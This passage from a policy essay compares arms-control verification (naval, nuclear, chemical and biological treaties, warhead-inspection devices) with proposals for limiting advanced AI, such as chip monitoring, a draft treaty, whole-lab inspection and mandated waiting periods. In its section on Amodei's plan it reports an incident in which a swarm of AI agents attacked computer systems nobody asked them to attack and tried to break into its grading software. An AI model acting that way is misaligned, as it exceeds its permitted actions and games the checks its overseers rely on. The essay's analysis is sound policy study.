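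None of these treaties tracked individual warheads. They did not limit warheads in storage or on short-range weapons, including an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 Russian short-range warheads. Limiting these would require inspectors to get much closer to the most secret objects either country owns.

Both agreements have now ended. Twenty-six years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and it later withdrew. Russia suspended its participation in New START's inspections and data exchanges in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. New START expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries with no agreed limit on their long-range weapons for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin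 complained that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). Inspectors still knew how to count missiles when New START lapsed, but the two governments had stopped cooperating.

### Poison gas and germs

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, had to account for a large civilian chemical industry, so its negotiators sorted chemicals into three lists. The first includes nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use, so a state may hold at most one tonne of first-list chemicals in total, for purposes such as research. The other two lists cover chemicals with more civilian uses, and inspectors visit plants that handle them above set quantities. A stockpile the size of an arsenal would therefore be a fairly clear violation. Under international inspection, the convention's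 members destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, finishing in the United States in July 2023.

Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. To make this acceptable, the convention provides for managed access, which lets the host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The host may cover equipment, switch off computers and put away papers. It may also limit inspectors to a few rooms they pick at random, or allow samples to be tested only for chemicals on the lists. If it holds something back, it must try to show in another way that it is complying. But no member has ever demanded a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well this would work against a government determined to hide something.

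The convention is much weaker against small amounts, because its rules were designed to find tonnes. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, yet international investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine. Chlorine has so many ordinary uses that it isn't on the convention's lists. In 2018 someone used a nerve agent to poison a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which had finished destroying its declared stockpile the year before.

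Biological weapons are harder to check on almost every count. The same fermenter can make a vaccine or anthrax, and a small sample of bacteria can grow into a dangerous quantity within days. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, therefore bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, which leaves much room for dispute over what is allowed. The convention created no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

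The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's original sponsors, but it expanded its own biological weapons programme at about the time the ban took effect. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but did not learn the programme's real size until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

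Inspectors might have found evidence of weapons work. When British and American specialists visited several of the sites in 1991, they saw equipment that made little sense for peaceful research, including a chamber built to withstand explosions, but their hosts denied any wrongdoing. The convention's members later spent years negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own defensive research. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, p₁ was higher than p₂.

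*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) separates two reasons why civilian uses make arms control difficult, both of which apply to biology. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need to see more to tell them apart. If the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, each inspection also reveals more about the inspected country.

### Proving that a warhead is real

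An agreement to dismantle warheads would need a way to tell a real warhead from a dummy without revealing its design. One approach is an information barrier, a machine that takes a sensitive measurement and displays only the permitted result. But each side has to trust the machine, which the host might have rigged to approve dummies or the inspectors to store secrets. Nobody can check the millions of components on a modern chip.

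*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a verification device built from about 500 simple parts, each large enough to X-ray or take apart. The device fires neutrons through an object, counts those that arrive within agreed windows of time, and discards all other data. Fast neutrons arrive first, so each window corresponds to a range of energies, and different kinds of uranium absorb neutrons of different energies. Only 15 of the parts carry the full signal. Inspectors can compare two objects placed behind a uranium foil, but because the foil's thickness is undisclosed, they cannot work out the composition of either object. In tests, the device distinguished highly enriched uranium plates from depleted ones. Someone could still tamper with a part before delivery, and the designers have yet to set out a full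 procedure for certifying the equipment.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes an inspection method that never records the secret. It uses tubes of gel in which neutrons leave bubbles. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads each tube with the number of bubbles needed to bring a real warhead's reading up to a fixed total of about 1,200. If the warhead would add 500 bubbles at one position, the host loads 700 there. A real warhead then gives about 1,200 in every tube, whatever its design. A dummy that adds 650 at that position brings the tube to 1,350, which exposes it as a fake.

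The host could cheat by preparing the tubes to match a dummy. The inspectors therefore choose a reference warhead they trust, for example from a missile on active duty, and decide at random which set of tubes goes with which object. Suppose there are ten objects, and all except the reference are dummies. The host can prepare nine false sets and one honest one, but has only a one-in-ten chance that the honest set ends up with the reference. If a mismatch still passes the test 10 per cent of the time, the chance of escape is

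1/10 + (0.1 × 9/10) = 0.19.

A second independent test cuts this to about 4 per cent. The experiment used aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads. Three of the four altered arrangements were unmistakably different. The fourth, with a single steel cube changed to aluminium, gave a result that chance would produce about once in 77 tests.

Cryptography can also protect records of where the warheads are. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose that each country give the other a coded entry for every warhead, which locks in the record without revealing it. Whenever a warhead moves, the owner sends a new entry with a mathematical proof that the move obeys the treaty. The other country can later ask the owner to reveal selected entries and compare them with its own information. The system combines American and Russian coding standards, so neither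 country has to rely on the other's. But the proof shows only that the entries follow the rules, and finding a warhead that was never entered would still take spies, satellites or inspectors.

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, use the term "structured transparency" for arrangements like these. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces agreed rules about who can learn what, when, and what they can do with it. One of their examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing its contents. They divide the idea into five parts, which fit a warhead inspection well.

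| Part | Meaning | In a warhead inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process information without seeing it | Inspectors never hold an image of the warhead |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the result to the secret | Every genuine warhead gives the same flat count |
| Input verification | The information comes from a source the parties trust | Inspectors pick the reference warhead themselves |
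| Output verification | The parties can check the processing | Inspectors test the detectors and examine the parts |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the rules alone | Both states agree on the measurements beforehand |

These methods ease three problems with sharing information. People who receive it can copy it and use it for something else. It is often hard to prove one fact without revealing others, as when someone shows a whole driving licence to prove her age. And an overseer trusted to see everything needs oversight too. A system that displays only an agreed answer gives the overseer much less to misuse.

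Structured transparency depends on knowing what to ask. A box of 500 parts can help establish whether one object is the same as another, because that question has a precise answer. The question of whether anyone is preparing a catastrophe has no such answer, so structured transparency would do much less to restrain the High-tech Panopticon.

### How much the record can support

The scores below are rough judgments. For nuclear safeguards, they describe the system with the Additional Protocol.

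| Case | Chokepoint | Bright line | Few actors | Shows in time | Reveals little else | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922 and 1930 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Held back large warships until the mid-1930s |
| Nuclear safeguards | Yes | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | No known secret fuel plants under the protocol; earlier rules missed several |
| Test ban, 1963 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No clear violation; tests moved underground |
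| INF and START | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after redesign | Large cuts; one serious alleged violation; both have ended |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Partly | Mostly | No | Only for arsenals | Mostly | Declared stockpiles destroyed; small-scale use continued |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | No | No | No | No | Massive secret Soviet violation |

Six cases cannot establish a rule, even if they fit the pattern neatly. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and only a few of those combinations have occurred. The conditions also tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which ones matter most. They come from the same cases they are supposed to explain, so a good fit is unsurprising. A treaty also counts as a success when nobody knows of a serious violation. By that standard, the Biological Weapons Convention might have looked like a success in 1978, before the anthrax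 leak.

A rival explanation is that states give up only weapons they value little, and accept inspectors because they have little to hide. Carl Robichaud argues in the magazine Asterisk that nuclear weapons have spread so little mainly because most countries weighed the advantages and drawbacks and decided against them. Alliances, export controls, the threat of sanctions and inspections all influenced that choice. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before a treaty required it. Even the INF Treaty left both sides with longer-range missiles that could hit many of the same targets.

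The two pairs of missile negotiations give Coe and Vaynman a partial answer. Each pair involved the same two countries and similar weapons, but only the second attempt succeeded, after monitoring had become easier or less intrusive. However, the Soviet Union also largely caught up with the United States in long-range missiles between 1964 and 1972, and Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds of the INF talks.

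The Soviet germ programme is harder to square with the rival explanation, that bans hold when the weapons have little value. The United States gave up germ weapons, which it valued little, but the Soviet Union signed the same ban and built more. A banned weapon can become more valuable to a state once its adversary has given it up. Low value may explain why governments sign a ban, but without checks it doesn't guarantee that all of them comply.

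States must still want limits before they can agree on them, as Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues. A state can accept limits even if it wants to change the world, as the Soviet Union did when it let American inspectors stand outside its missile factory. Trachtenberg (2025) is therefore too sweeping when he argues, in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, that Russia and China cannot reach meaningful agreements with the United States because they want to overturn the existing order. The parties also need not want the same thing from an agreement. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, including disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side.

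Judging by this record, an agreement that fails most of the five conditions will probably not restrain a government that wants to cheat. An agreement that meets all five can work, but only as long as the parties want it. New START, for example, expired even though it met all five.

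## Proposals for targeted limits on advanced AI

Advanced AI would be harder to inspect than battleships and probably easier than biological weapons. A trained model is a file that people can copy, but training a leading one takes thousands of specialised chips in a large building that draws a great deal of power. Most proposals for an international agreement therefore start with the chips, but they differ over how much else inspectors would have to see.

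### Chips as a chokepoint

Few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Most AI chips come from a TSMC process that probably only two or three plants can run. Two or three firms dominate the supply of the fast memory that the chips need, and ASML is still the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base a draft treaty on this supply chain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to stop the race to build superintelligence. They note that China is developing its own supply chain, so inspectors may have more companies to watch in future.

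Large groups of finished chips are also easy to find. Scher and colleagues write that a data centre with the computing capacity of 100,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and that intelligence services could probably find one with the capacity of 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

Nuclear inspectors rely on uranium and plutonium in much the same way, but the comparison has limits. The export-control specialist who rejected it complained that chips have too many harmless uses. Models are also harder to track, because a thief can copy one and leave the original in place, whereas stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves a shortfall that inspectors can find. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models using more computing power than the draft treaty would allow,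 and had released many of them for anyone to download, so inspectors cannot get those back. Controlling chips can therefore restrict the training of new models much better than the use of existing ones.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The draft treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues think that nobody knows how to make such a system safe and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They want the United States and China to lead a halt that might last for decades. The treaty's main limits are on the total number of operations used in training.

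| Operations used in training | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | Up to 7 days | Up to 2 minutes |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve | 7 days to 2 years | 2 minutes to 3 hours |
| Over 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions such as medical technology | Over 2 years | Over 3 hours |

The times for 16 chips come from the draft, and the last column uses the same assumptions for a large data centre. A separate limit of 10²³ operations applies to further training of existing models.

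Under the proposal, anyone could keep up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, without telling the authorities. Larger groups of chips would have to be in declared facilities under continuous monitoring, because a big data centre could exceed the limit on training compute in an afternoon, too quickly for annual inspections to catch. A small violation would not be a disaster in itself, since the existing Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit to train. A training run a thousand times over the limit would occupy 100,000 chips for about four months. Other governments would have at most that long to respond, and less if the violator had more chips.

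States would have 120 days to find and register their chips. Owners could keep them, but would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any and could destroy them only under supervision. At each site, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. With current methods, chips have to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one, so inspectors could also require slow connections between the chips. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

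Better algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips, so the draft also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for training it outside monitored facilities, and more capable AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which only to monitor. Scientists could still work freely on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations.

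American law has a precedent for keeping science secret, though not an encouraging one. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. They might have in 1979, when a magazine planned to reveal the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped its case.

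Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are probably critical. Officials could plausibly keep track of that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions know the basics of the field. The draft's commentary concedes that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might be able to pursue a new approach to AI, and they would be the hardest to detect under the treaty.

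### Vetoes, air strikes and secrets

Each country would have to admit inspectors to suspicious sites within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But an Executive Council would have to approve each visit by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. Baruch feared a similar problem in 1946, when he tried to abolish the Soviet veto over punishment.

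The draft partly makes up for this by letting both powers spy on each other and act on what they find. If a state has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, it may sabotage the project, seize the chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Other members promise not to treat such an attack as aggression. The council would review the attack afterwards, but an attacker with a seat on the council could presumably block a finding against itself.

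These threats would be credible mostly against weaker states. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges, the June 2025 air strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq, but neither country had nuclear weapons. An American strike on a data centre in China, or a Chinese strike on one in Nevada, would risk a nuclear war. The treaty would therefore be least able to stop its two most important members. If one of them cheated, the treaty would still give the other time to build its own system. That may be enough to deter cheating, but it is not the outcome the treaty's designers want.

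The draft protects secrets from the public much better than from the two governments. A company that wanted approval for a medium-sized run would have to show inspectors all its code and training data. Inspectors could not carry data away, and the facility would log what they looked at. However, the treaty's technical body would have to share everything it learned with both Washington and Beijing. This might reveal little about methods, because approved runs could use only those on an agreed list, which both sides would already know, but the training data could still be sensitive.

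A more basic problem is that the draft's reason for letting people keep running existing models may no longer hold. In August 2025, these models did not seem capable enough to speed up AI research much. By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive thought existing models were speeding up AI research across the industry, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) he attributed the recent acceleration mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If he is right, inspectors would also have to examine what people use existing models for. Scher and colleagues had warned that this would take more invasive measures and might become impossible.

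### Getting rid of the chips

Some advocates of a halt would dismantle the entire supply chain for AI chips. They argue that stopping AI is easier than regulating it, at least once governments have agreed to try. For example, if factories keep making chips and a shipment goes missing, China has to take America's word that it was lost, whereas if all the factories are gone, building any new one violates the agreement.

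Rules about use also require governments to agree on which uses are safe. No tests can yet show that an AI system will not act against its users, and each government would prefer tests that suited its own companies. Even a fixed list of approved models might not be enough, because better software tools can make an old model more capable without further training.

The advocates' best argument is that a state that left their treaty would first have to rebuild the chip industry, which would give other governments years to negotiate or intervene. A state that left an ordinary AI treaty would still have its chips, and could start training a more powerful model at once or adapt an existing one within days. Scher and colleagues agree that rebuilding might take a decade or more, but they would keep the chips because they think inspectors can monitor them and they don't want to lose everything that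 existing AI can do.

The easiest agreement to check may not be the best one, because removing the chips would give up the benefits of AI along with the dangers. The argument also counts a government's temptation to cheat as a weakness of regulation but does not count a government's refusal to sign as a weakness of a halt, even though rivalry between the two countries causes both.

### Inspectors inside the companies

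In AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), Choussat and Khoja propose relying on human inspectors instead of new technology. Under "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk around the offices and data centres, question staff, and read, but not change, the companies' messages, work logs, code and records of computer use.

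Most of the records inspectors would need already exist. According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and keep logs of every experiment. Inspectors could use AI to search the logs and then look into anything suspicious themselves.

Inspectors with this much access could enforce more detailed rules than a limit on computing power. They might allow a company to train a model for medicine but not to make it better at designing other AI systems. To prevent AI from improving itself without human control, they could audit the jobs that use the most computing power, limit how long AI agents work unsupervised, and forbid agents from starting training runs. They could also block the release of a model that had become too capable. If one country threw the inspectors out, the other could cut off its chip supplies or sabotage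 its training runs.

Companies would lose most of their secrets to a rival state, but Choussat and Khoja argue that companies are already losing them. Employees move between companies and publish their research, spies can bribe or coerce staff, and hackers can get in through the software or the hardware supply chain. A state facing the trade-off that kept inspectors out of British aircraft factories can safely accept a high chance of detection, p₂, if its rival already knows what the inspectors would see.

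This reply probably claims too much. If spies already saw everything, the two governments would hardly need inspectors. A spy may steal a finished model without learning what a company is doing from day to day, so inspectors would probably learn some secrets that spies had not. The companies would also lose any chance of keeping secrets better in future.

Choussat and Khoja compare the inspectors they propose to the Americans and Russians who counted warheads at each other's bases, but those warhead inspectors saw little more than covered shapes on a missile. Inspecting a whole lab is much closer to the "anytime, anywhere" inspections that the Americans demanded and then dropped in the 1980s than to the inspections allowed by the treaties they signed.

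### Whether this is still targeted

Whole-lab inspection would be close to total surveillance for the people inside the companies. The inspectors could see nearly everything an engineer typed at work, including a complaint about her manager or a message to her husband. Total surveillance, as defined, need not cover everyone, so the system would also fit much of the definition if the leading AI companies are the actors most able to cause a catastrophe.

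Monitoring about 5,000 technical staff would still affect fewer than one person in a million worldwide. A false-alarm rate that would produce 8 million suspects worldwide would produce only five among these employees, and inspectors could talk to all five. The inspectors would also know roughly what to look for, such as an unapproved training run, and could study thousands of past runs to learn how to recognize one.

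The engineer can also quit. Her company was already recording her screen when she took the job, and nobody would watch her at home. Bankers and nuclear plant workers accept inspectors at work, but few of them have a foreign government reading their messages. An official in Beijing who learned about her debts or her affair could use them to recruit her as a spy, and a colleague with relatives in China would be even more vulnerable. On the republican account of freedom, both would be less free even if no official ever tried to recruit them.

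Staff might also become more careful about what they wrote. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading companies signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for slowing down AI. People who organise such letters need to talk to each other, and a government that disliked the letter could read their drafts. Rules could reduce the harm, for example by keeping inspectors out of personal messages or letting software search them first, but each rule would also give the other side a new reason for distrust.

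Whole-lab inspection is therefore still targeted in the way that matters most for society, because it leaves almost everyone alone. But within the few buildings it covers, inspectors would read everything to find a few forbidden acts, as the High-tech Panopticon would everywhere.

### Slower progress, as the developers propose it

Amodei wants AI companies to slow down without stopping. In his September essay he gave two reasons. AI had begun to improve itself quickly, and in an incident involving OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to break into the software grading them. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them, but that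 an extra year or two could be very valuable now.

His plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic has committed to this and begun working with such evaluators. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits. Their governments would help, since some forms of cooperation between competitors raise legal problems. Finally, democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments.

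In November, Amodei (2026) turned this into principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

This waiting period would slow companies most when progress was fastest. Suppose a company needs 180 days to build each new generation. A wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen that by at most a third to a half, since people and older models could keep working during it. If AI had cut the time to 30 days, the same wait could make it three to four times as long. But a fixed wait does not ensure that anyone solves the safety problems before it ends.

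Reaching an agreement with China is the harder part. Amodei wants to coordinate with Beijing while keeping American export controls on chips, and to slow down without giving up the American lead. Chinese leaders might see this much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan, as a proposal that they stop while they are behind. The draft treaty treats China better and gives states a reason to join, since members could normally buy chips from each other. Amodei defends the controls on the grounds that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. That is a serious reason to keep them, but keeping them makes an agreement less likely.

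Critics also ask why a developer should design the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. A limit on everyone's speed could protect the company in front. This is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to set the limit and for governments to pay the evaluators, though it doesn't show that the limit is a bad idea.

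On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on AI capability itself, The Next Web reported. Companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The suggested measure was perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gave the correct next word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would score lower. A company could publish this score without revealing much about how it built the model.

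Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to cooperate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. He also thought that limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. A model might then become much better at carrying out a long cyberattack while its perplexity hardly changed, which would be a serious flaw in a safety limit.

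The draft treaty avoids this problem by counting reinforcement learning towards its limit on operations. But the number of operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capability too, but chose computing power because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Inspectors can enforce a limit on operations in advance, whereas a company learns a model's perplexity only by training it.

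The main designs compare as follows on the four questions that apply to any system of watching.

| Design | Who is watched | Which acts | By whom | Power to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Owners of more than 16 H100s, chip makers and some researchers | Large training runs, moving chips and restricted research | American and Chinese inspectors, a technical body and national spies | Refusal of training runs, sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force |
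| Removal of the chip industry | Anyone who could make or keep AI chips | Making or keeping them | Left to negotiators | Years in which to negotiate or intervene |
| Whole-lab inspection | Staff of the leading AI companies | Nearly everything they do at work | Inspectors from the rival state | Blocking a model's release; export controls or sabotage if access ends |
| Amodei's plan | Leading AI companies | Risky training and the use of AI to build AI | Embedded evaluators and governments | A compulsory wait, or a government order to stop |
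| Altman and Brockman's limits | Leading AI companies | Exceeding an agreed level of ability | Companies that have agreed on the limits | No further advance without adequate safeguards |

### Looking for a hidden project

All these designs would fail if a government could build a powerful system somewhere else. AI is software, and an inspector cannot find a secret project by looking at a building from space. The usual reply is that the project needs chips. Choussat and Khoja suggest comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the chips inspectors have seen, then using satellite images and electricity data to look for the rest.

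Inspectors would have to account for nearly every chip. Suppose, hypothetically, that the records list 10 million chips and inspectors can account for 99 per cent of them. The missing 1 per cent is 100,000 chips, enough for one of the very largest data centres. To be sure that no more than 1,000 were missing, inspectors would have to account for 99.99 per cent. Chips also break, and owners throw old ones away, so the draft treaty counts a broken chip as a working one until someone certifies its destruction.

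Still, an error of this kind need not be fatal. A hundred thousand missing chips are much less dangerous scattered among thousands of small firms than gathered in one place, where spies and satellites are good at finding them. A secret project would also need skilled people, some of whom might be afraid of what they were building, and the draft treaty offers asylum to anyone who reports such a project. But the Soviet Union hid the real size of its biological weapons programme until 1989, even though the programme had a huge staff.

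### Where governments stood in December 2026

No government had accepted any of these designs by early December 2026. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. They added that neither would want to stop alone, since an American pause might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up.

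Choussat and Khoja expect a shock to change this, because mass unemployment, terrorism and rogue AI agents would threaten both countries regardless of which one built the system. That shared danger is real, but the United States and the Soviet Union also shared the danger of nuclear war in 1946 and could not agree on who would give up what first.

The American government has so far relied on AI companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September, President Trump brought the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to the White House, where they signed a one-page accord that he called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." The accord calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and leaves open the possibility of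 later laws. Amodei called it only "a start". His own proposals for Congress then met a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called them "regulatory capture".

At a summit in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, quoted the US Treasury Secretary in November as saying that the dialogue had launched. According to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while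 President Xi said that AI must develop under human control.

The American and Chinese governments use different words for what they are discussing. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The American one refers to "Super Intelligence", Trump's new name for AI in general, and the Chinese one to "AI". A treaty to ban superintelligence would now need to state at the outset that it does not ban AI in general.

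An incident channel does not itself set limits, though it can come shortly before them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the nuclear test ban that August. But they had already been negotiating over tests for years, whereas the United States and China have not publicly begun to negotiate limits on AI.

Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. His office said Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could bring them into the same negotiations. The independent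 checks will probably be the hardest to negotiate, because the members would have to decide who carries them out and what those people may see.

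## Whether narrow monitoring stays narrow

A limit on computing power would at first affect only a few large data centres. Critics doubt that it could stay that narrow. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable AI with less computing, so inspectors would have to look at smaller and smaller groups of chips. A targeted agreement might therefore gradually expand into total surveillance.

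### A threshold that has to fall

Suppose training a model with dangerous abilities takes 10²⁵ operations today, and governments set their monitoring threshold there. If better methods cut the requirement to a third every year, training a model with the same abilities would take about 4 × 10²² operations after five years, or 243 times fewer. A threshold still fixed at 10²⁵ would not cover a model trained that way. Lowering the threshold along with the requirement would cover it, but would also subject far more people to monitoring.

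The threefold fall is only an illustration. Two figures in the table come from the draft treaty: 16 H100 chips perform 10²² operations in about a week and cost about $500,000.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s for a 90-day run | Cost of the chips | Who might own that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 1,240 | $39 million | AI companies, cloud providers and governments |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 140 | $4.3 million | Large universities and many ordinary companies |
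| 4 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 15 | $480,000 | Small firms and single research groups |
| 5 | 4 × 10²² | 5 | $160,000 | A wealthy hobbyist |

By the fourth year, the training run fits on 16 chips, a number the draft treaty would let anyone keep without reporting them. Nuclear inspectors have never had this problem, because the amount of plutonium they look for is still 8 kg. If that amount had shrunk at the same rate, it would have been 33 grams after five years.

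The threshold has to fall only if the danger lies in a fixed level of ability. Governments that mainly fear whichever system is the most capable could raise it instead. The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a threshold meant for the leading developers could rise with their models and never cover a university. But a rising threshold would do nothing about an older model that could guide someone through making a pathogen, which would remain just as dangerous after better models overtook it.

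### How fast the requirement is falling

The real rate is probably faster than threefold a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by the research group Epoch AI in February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Many earlier estimates were lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of about three- or fourfold, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates sixfold, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold.

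For an agreement about proliferation, the most important factor is how much computing latecomers need to match an existing model. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, tracked the least computing anyone had used to reach each level of ability. That amount fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, depending on how one averages the results.

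Progress may have sped up since then. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed how well OpenAI's models, before the later stages of training, predict the company's own code. The models' error score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The newer models may also have had more computing or better data, so the computing requirement isn't necessarily falling seven times as fast.

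How long an agreement protects anyone depends on this rate. Let C be the number of operations that a dangerous model needs now, c the number that an unwatched group of chips can perform, and g the factor by which the requirement falls each year. The unwatched group can train the model after

T = log(C/c) / log g

years. With C at 10²⁵, and 16 H100s running for 90 days, the results are as follows.

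| Yearly fall in computing needed | Basis | Years until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 6.3 |
| Threefold | The illustration above | 4.0 |
| Tenfold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.9 |
| Fiftyfold | High end of Epoch AI's range | 1.1 |

These estimates are shaky because companies often keep their training compute secret, and a model can do well on tests without being equally useful elsewhere. The gains may also be smaller for people with few chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes in how developers build and train models, both of which help more at larger scales. In one comparison, a modern design was 6 times as efficient as an older one in a tiny training run, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. If this pattern holds, a ban on large runs would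 slow the progress that undermines the ban, and a small secret project would gain less from new methods than the table implies.

But small developers can also catch up by training a new model on the output of a better one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of the better model's ability for 3 per cent of the computing. An agreement that lets people keep using existing models also leaves many models available for this kind of training.

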